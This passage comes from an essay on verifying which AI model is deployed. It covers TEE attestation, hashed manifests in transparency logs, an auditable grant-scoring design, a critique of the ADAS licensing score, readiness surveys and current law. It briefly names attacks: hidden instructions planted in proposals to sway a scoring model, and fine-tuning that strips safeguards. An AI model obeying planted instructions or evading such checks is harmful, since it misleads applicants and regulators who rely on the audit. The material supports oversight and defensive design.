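Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% for the operations they call common, but they calculate it as a share of the new total time. The largest increase over the original time for these operations is about 13%. That is still small for an evaluation that takes eight minutes and covers all 57 MMLU subjects at full precision.

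The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, which searches for attacks much as ProVerif does, and confirmed that it met their security goals. They assumed that nobody swaps the GPU after the secure connection is set up, and they excluded physical attacks and side channels. An owner with a stolen processor key could therefore sign any score.

### Publishing the approved configuration first

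A hash in an attestation report is useful only if everyone agrees which hash was approved. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a way to settle this in advance for a public agency that uses a model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to hide its scoring rubric so that applicants don't write for the model, but a rejected applicant should be able to have someone check that the agency used the rubric it had adopted.

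When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest with the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software. It puts the manifest in a transparency log before scoring any proposals. If it later changes the rubric, it can't pretend that the new one is the original.

Each proposal then goes through these steps:

1. The agency's software hashes the original file. It strips out hidden material that might contain instructions to the model, such as metadata and invisible characters, and keeps a record of anything suspicious.
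2. It hashes the cleaned text and sends it to the TEE, where the approved model scores it.
3. The TEE signs a bundle containing the scores, the hashes of the original and cleaned files, the measurement of the model and rubric, the attestation report and a timestamp.
4. A human panel reads the scores along with the original proposal and makes the funding decision.

An auditor can compare the bundle with the manifest and the original file. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the auditor should repeat it to check that the agency didn't drop a paragraph that would have helped the applicant.

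The hospital's committee could also publish the hashes of version 3, its prompt and its settings before the hospital uses the system on any patient. After an accident, neither the owner nor the hospital could then claim that the committee had approved something else.

The grant paper acknowledges that an agency that keeps its own manifest has a conflict of interest, and that an independent keeper, such as a regulator, would be preferable. It also notes that a biased rubric would still produce valid bundles. It gives no measurements of the design's speed or cost.

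### A licence that software can read

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable licence based on an AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS). This is one author's proposal, and no regulator has adopted it. The score would cover the whole deployment, including the model, its data, the actions it may take, the people overseeing it, its shutdown controls and its intended use in a particular jurisdiction. If the hospital were licensed to use version 3 for adult patients, it would need another decision before using it for children.

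The system gives each deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for Risk (R), Alignment (A), Externality (E), Control (C) and Auditability (T). Alignment means how well the system follows human goals and regulations, and Externality means its effects on third parties. The basic rule is:

approve if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ threshold

Using the lowest score prevents a developer from making up for a missing off switch with excellent records. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also pass the threshold.

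But the paper defines Risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, and Externality as the magnitude of third-party impacts. On both scales, a higher number would mean a worse system, and the paper never says to reverse them. Elsewhere it says that approval should end if the Risk score falls below its threshold, which makes sense only if a high score means low risk. In this invented example, the threshold is 70:

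| System | R | A | E | C | T | Lowest score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer system, scored as defined | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | Denied |
| More harmful system, scored as defined | 95 | 90 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Approved |
| Safer system, R and E reversed | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | Approved |
| More harmful system, R and E reversed | 5 | 90 | 5 | 90 | 90 | 5 | Denied |

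Saparning presumably intended the reversed scales, and subtracting both scores from 100 would fix the rule. A standard that software enforces must state the reversal explicitly. The confidence intervals need the same correction, because the cautious estimate of harm is the high end of the interval.

An approved deployment gets a signed certificate that lists its scope, the policy version, the decision, an expiry date and any conditions, such as extra logging or a human veto. The certificate also contains a hash of the audit package, which holds the evidence and test results behind the decision. The authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, if the evidence proves wrong, if the system changes beyond its approved scope, or if regulators change the thresholds. Any suspension or revocation is published in a transparency log.

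The certificate's listed contents include no measurements of the approved system, so a key broker that received it could confirm that somebody had licensed a deployment, but not that the hospital's server matched it. For the broker to check the match, the authority would have to add the approved hashes to the certificate, and the broker would have to compare them with the server's report.

Saparning also overstates what hashes can do by claiming that a mismatch would expose a fake audit. A mismatch exposes changes made to the audit after it was hashed. If the auditor invented the results before then, the hash would still match.

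### Are these methods ready for regulators?

Two 2026 surveys by Ansari rate how close such methods are to use in regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April) covers hardware, and *Beyond Training* (September) covers inference. Because the surveys share an author, their ratings are not independent.

| Method | Rating | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centers in person | Deployable now | Ansari |
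| Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term | Ansari |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access to the chips | Needs research and development | Ansari |
| Attested inference in a TEE | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | *Beyond Training* |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Needs research and development, about 5 to 10 years | *Beyond Training* |
| Evaluation reports that rely on the developer's word | Deployable now | *Beyond Training* |
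| Evaluation results that outsiders can verify cryptographically | Needs research and development | *Beyond Training* |

The last rating seems too cautious, since PAL\*M already produces such results on commercially available chips. No major provider offers these results, however, and *Beyond Training* found that none of the vendors it examined cryptographically signed their evaluation results. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement. A second rater checked seven of that survey's 20 mechanisms and rated two of them more cautiously.

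*Beyond Training* rates none of its mechanisms as adequate against a state that runs models on its own machines, and gives TEE attestation only partial credit in that case. Attestation works better against someone who fine-tunes a model after its approval, because the fine-tuning that can remove safeguards built into the weights also changes the weight hash.

Ansari argues that hardware for regulation doesn't have to be tamper-proof. For companies, cheating only has to cost more than complying, and for states, cheating has to leave traces that inspectors can find. This standard is sensible, but Ansari expects companies to attack mostly through software. Researchers built a memory interposer for $159 in September, so companies can afford physical attacks too.

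### What does the law ask for?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the White House accord of September 2026 requires runtime attestation. Bills pending in the US Congress could add this requirement.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* says this threshold does not address inference. It also finds that no legal framework yet exists for compelling attestation in a form that protects users' privacy.

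The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring after release. According to Saparning, companies mainly use documents and occasional assessments to show that they comply. A company could include attestation reports among its records, but a regulator that received only the documents would still have to take the company's word for which model was running.

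The White House accord is a voluntary agreement with six AI companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it doesn't specify a single testing method.

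An auditor could still ask a company to prove which model it is serving. According to NDTV Profit, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those standards could include attestation, although the accord does not require it.

### Should permission depend on a machine's check?

One reason to tie a deployed model to its evaluation or licence is that people make mistakes. An engineer can deploy version 4 with version 3's paperwork, and nobody may notice for months. *Attestable Audits* lists mixed-up audit results and accidental deployment of the wrong version among the errors its system prevents. A broker that compares hashes would catch the mismatch before the server loaded the weights, whereas an inspector might find it only after a patient had been harmed.

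Automatic checks could also make regulation cheaper. A model's owner could prove a test result to many regulators without giving any of them the weights. The paper also predicts that developers will take over much of the cost of audits from agencies with small budgets.

The computing overhead is no longer a serious objection for a model that runs on protected GPUs, but the burden of repeated approval may be. If the owner releases a new version every month and the doctors need a month to test each one, the approved version will always be at least a month old. An urgent fix would also have to wait, unless the rules allowed small changes without a full test.

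A licensing scheme also gives power to whoever runs it. Saparning presents "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" as strategic advantages of ADAS, but for a hospital they mean higher fees and no alternative supplier. Ansari warns that big AI companies could capture such a system, that oppressive governments could misuse it, and that countries which import chips may object to control by the few countries that make them.

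Relying on several chip makers would reduce this power. *Attestable Audits* suggests running the same audit on different manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of those systems could leak the weights or the test questions.

Open-weight models limit what any licence can achieve, because someone who has downloaded one can run it on their own hardware, where no key broker can withhold the weights and no regulator receives an attestation report. But a hospital can still refuse to use an open-weight model that comes without attestation. The check is easier than for a closed model, because the hospital can download the weights and calculate the reference value itself.

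False assurance is harder to prevent. A doctor who sees "licensed" next to a summary may read it less carefully, although the licence doesn't show whether that patient's summary is correct. The hospital could reduce this risk by showing details of the evaluation, such as its date, the group of patients tested and the known errors. A doctor treating a child could then see, for example, that the test included only adults.
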